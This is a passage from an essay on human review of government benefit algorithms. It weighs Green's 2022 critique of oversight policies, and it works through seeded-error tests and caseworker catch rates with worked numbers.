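### Green's case against relying on oversight

A well-kept log doesn't settle whether the office should use the system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign them, partly because of automation bias. The policies can therefore legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. When something goes wrong, the blame also tends to fall on that reviewer, although somebody else built the system and chose to use it.

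Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine this justification, and the agency should get democratic approval before it adopts the algorithm.

Imperfect review can be better than none and still leave claimants worse off than they were before the office bought the system. Suppose caseworkers wrongly stopped three payments a week before the purchase, and the benefits system now proposes 30 wrong stops a week, of which caseworkers catch 75%. Compared with using the same system without review, about 22 claimants a week keep money they would otherwise have lost. But about eight wrongful stops a week still get past review, which is more than the original three. Green's concern is that the promise of review helped persuade the office to buy the system.

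Oversight rules can also give people a legal remedy. The patients suing Cigna have a stronger case because they can rely on the promise of a medical director's decision and on a California law that allows only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. However, Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before ProPublica's report, so the rules alone didn't make anyone check what the doctors were doing.

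Proving that oversight works before a system is in use is also difficult. A trial can't fully reproduce a long queue or a reviewer's third year in the job. The office could still test its caseworkers on past files, start with a small share of real cases, and keep seeding errors after that. In a 2023 article on the AI Act, Laux also accepts that overseers can fail. He proposes building institutions around distrust of them, for example by having people decide together and limiting how long they hold the role.

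Green's demand for evidence seems right to me for decisions like stopping a benefit, where someone can lose her home because of a mistake. Requiring public approval for every system that sorts letters or schedules appointments would cost more than it is worth. A seeded-error test is cheap, so an agency that says a human checks every case has little excuse for not running one.

### When the catch rate is poor

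Before its first test, the office should decide what result would make it change something. Otherwise, it may find reasons to accept any result. The right response depends on which errors caseworkers missed.

In the example, the reviewers caught 37 of the 40 seeds that didn't involve back pay, so they were reading the files. They missed 12 of the 20 that did, probably because they didn't know the rule or didn't see the payslip in time. The office should show the rule and the payslip on the screen. If reviewers mention back pay in their notes but still approve the stop, the office should find out whether they misunderstood the rule or felt unable to reject. If they miss every type of error, and mostly in short reviews, they probably have too many files, and the office needs more staff or fewer requests.

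It is often easier to improve the system than the reviewers. If there are 30 wrong stops a week and caseworkers catch 75% of them, an average of 7.5 get through. If a new field for back pay cuts the wrong stops to ten, only 2.5 get through at the same catch rate. To get the same result through review alone, caseworkers would have to catch about 92% of the original 30. The catch rate may fall, though, because the remaining errors will be rarer and perhaps harder to spot.

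The office should also help the claimants it has already failed by re-examining past approvals that might involve back pay. Meanwhile, it should keep the system from proposing new stops in such cases.

The office should then test again with new seeds. If caseworkers catch 51 out of 60 this time, the rate has risen from 75% to 85%, but that difference could easily be chance, so the office needs several more rounds before it can claim an improvement. If caseworkers still miss most of the back-pay errors after that, the office shouldn't let the system propose stops in those cases. It should keep paying the claimants until a caseworker has worked out their earnings herself.
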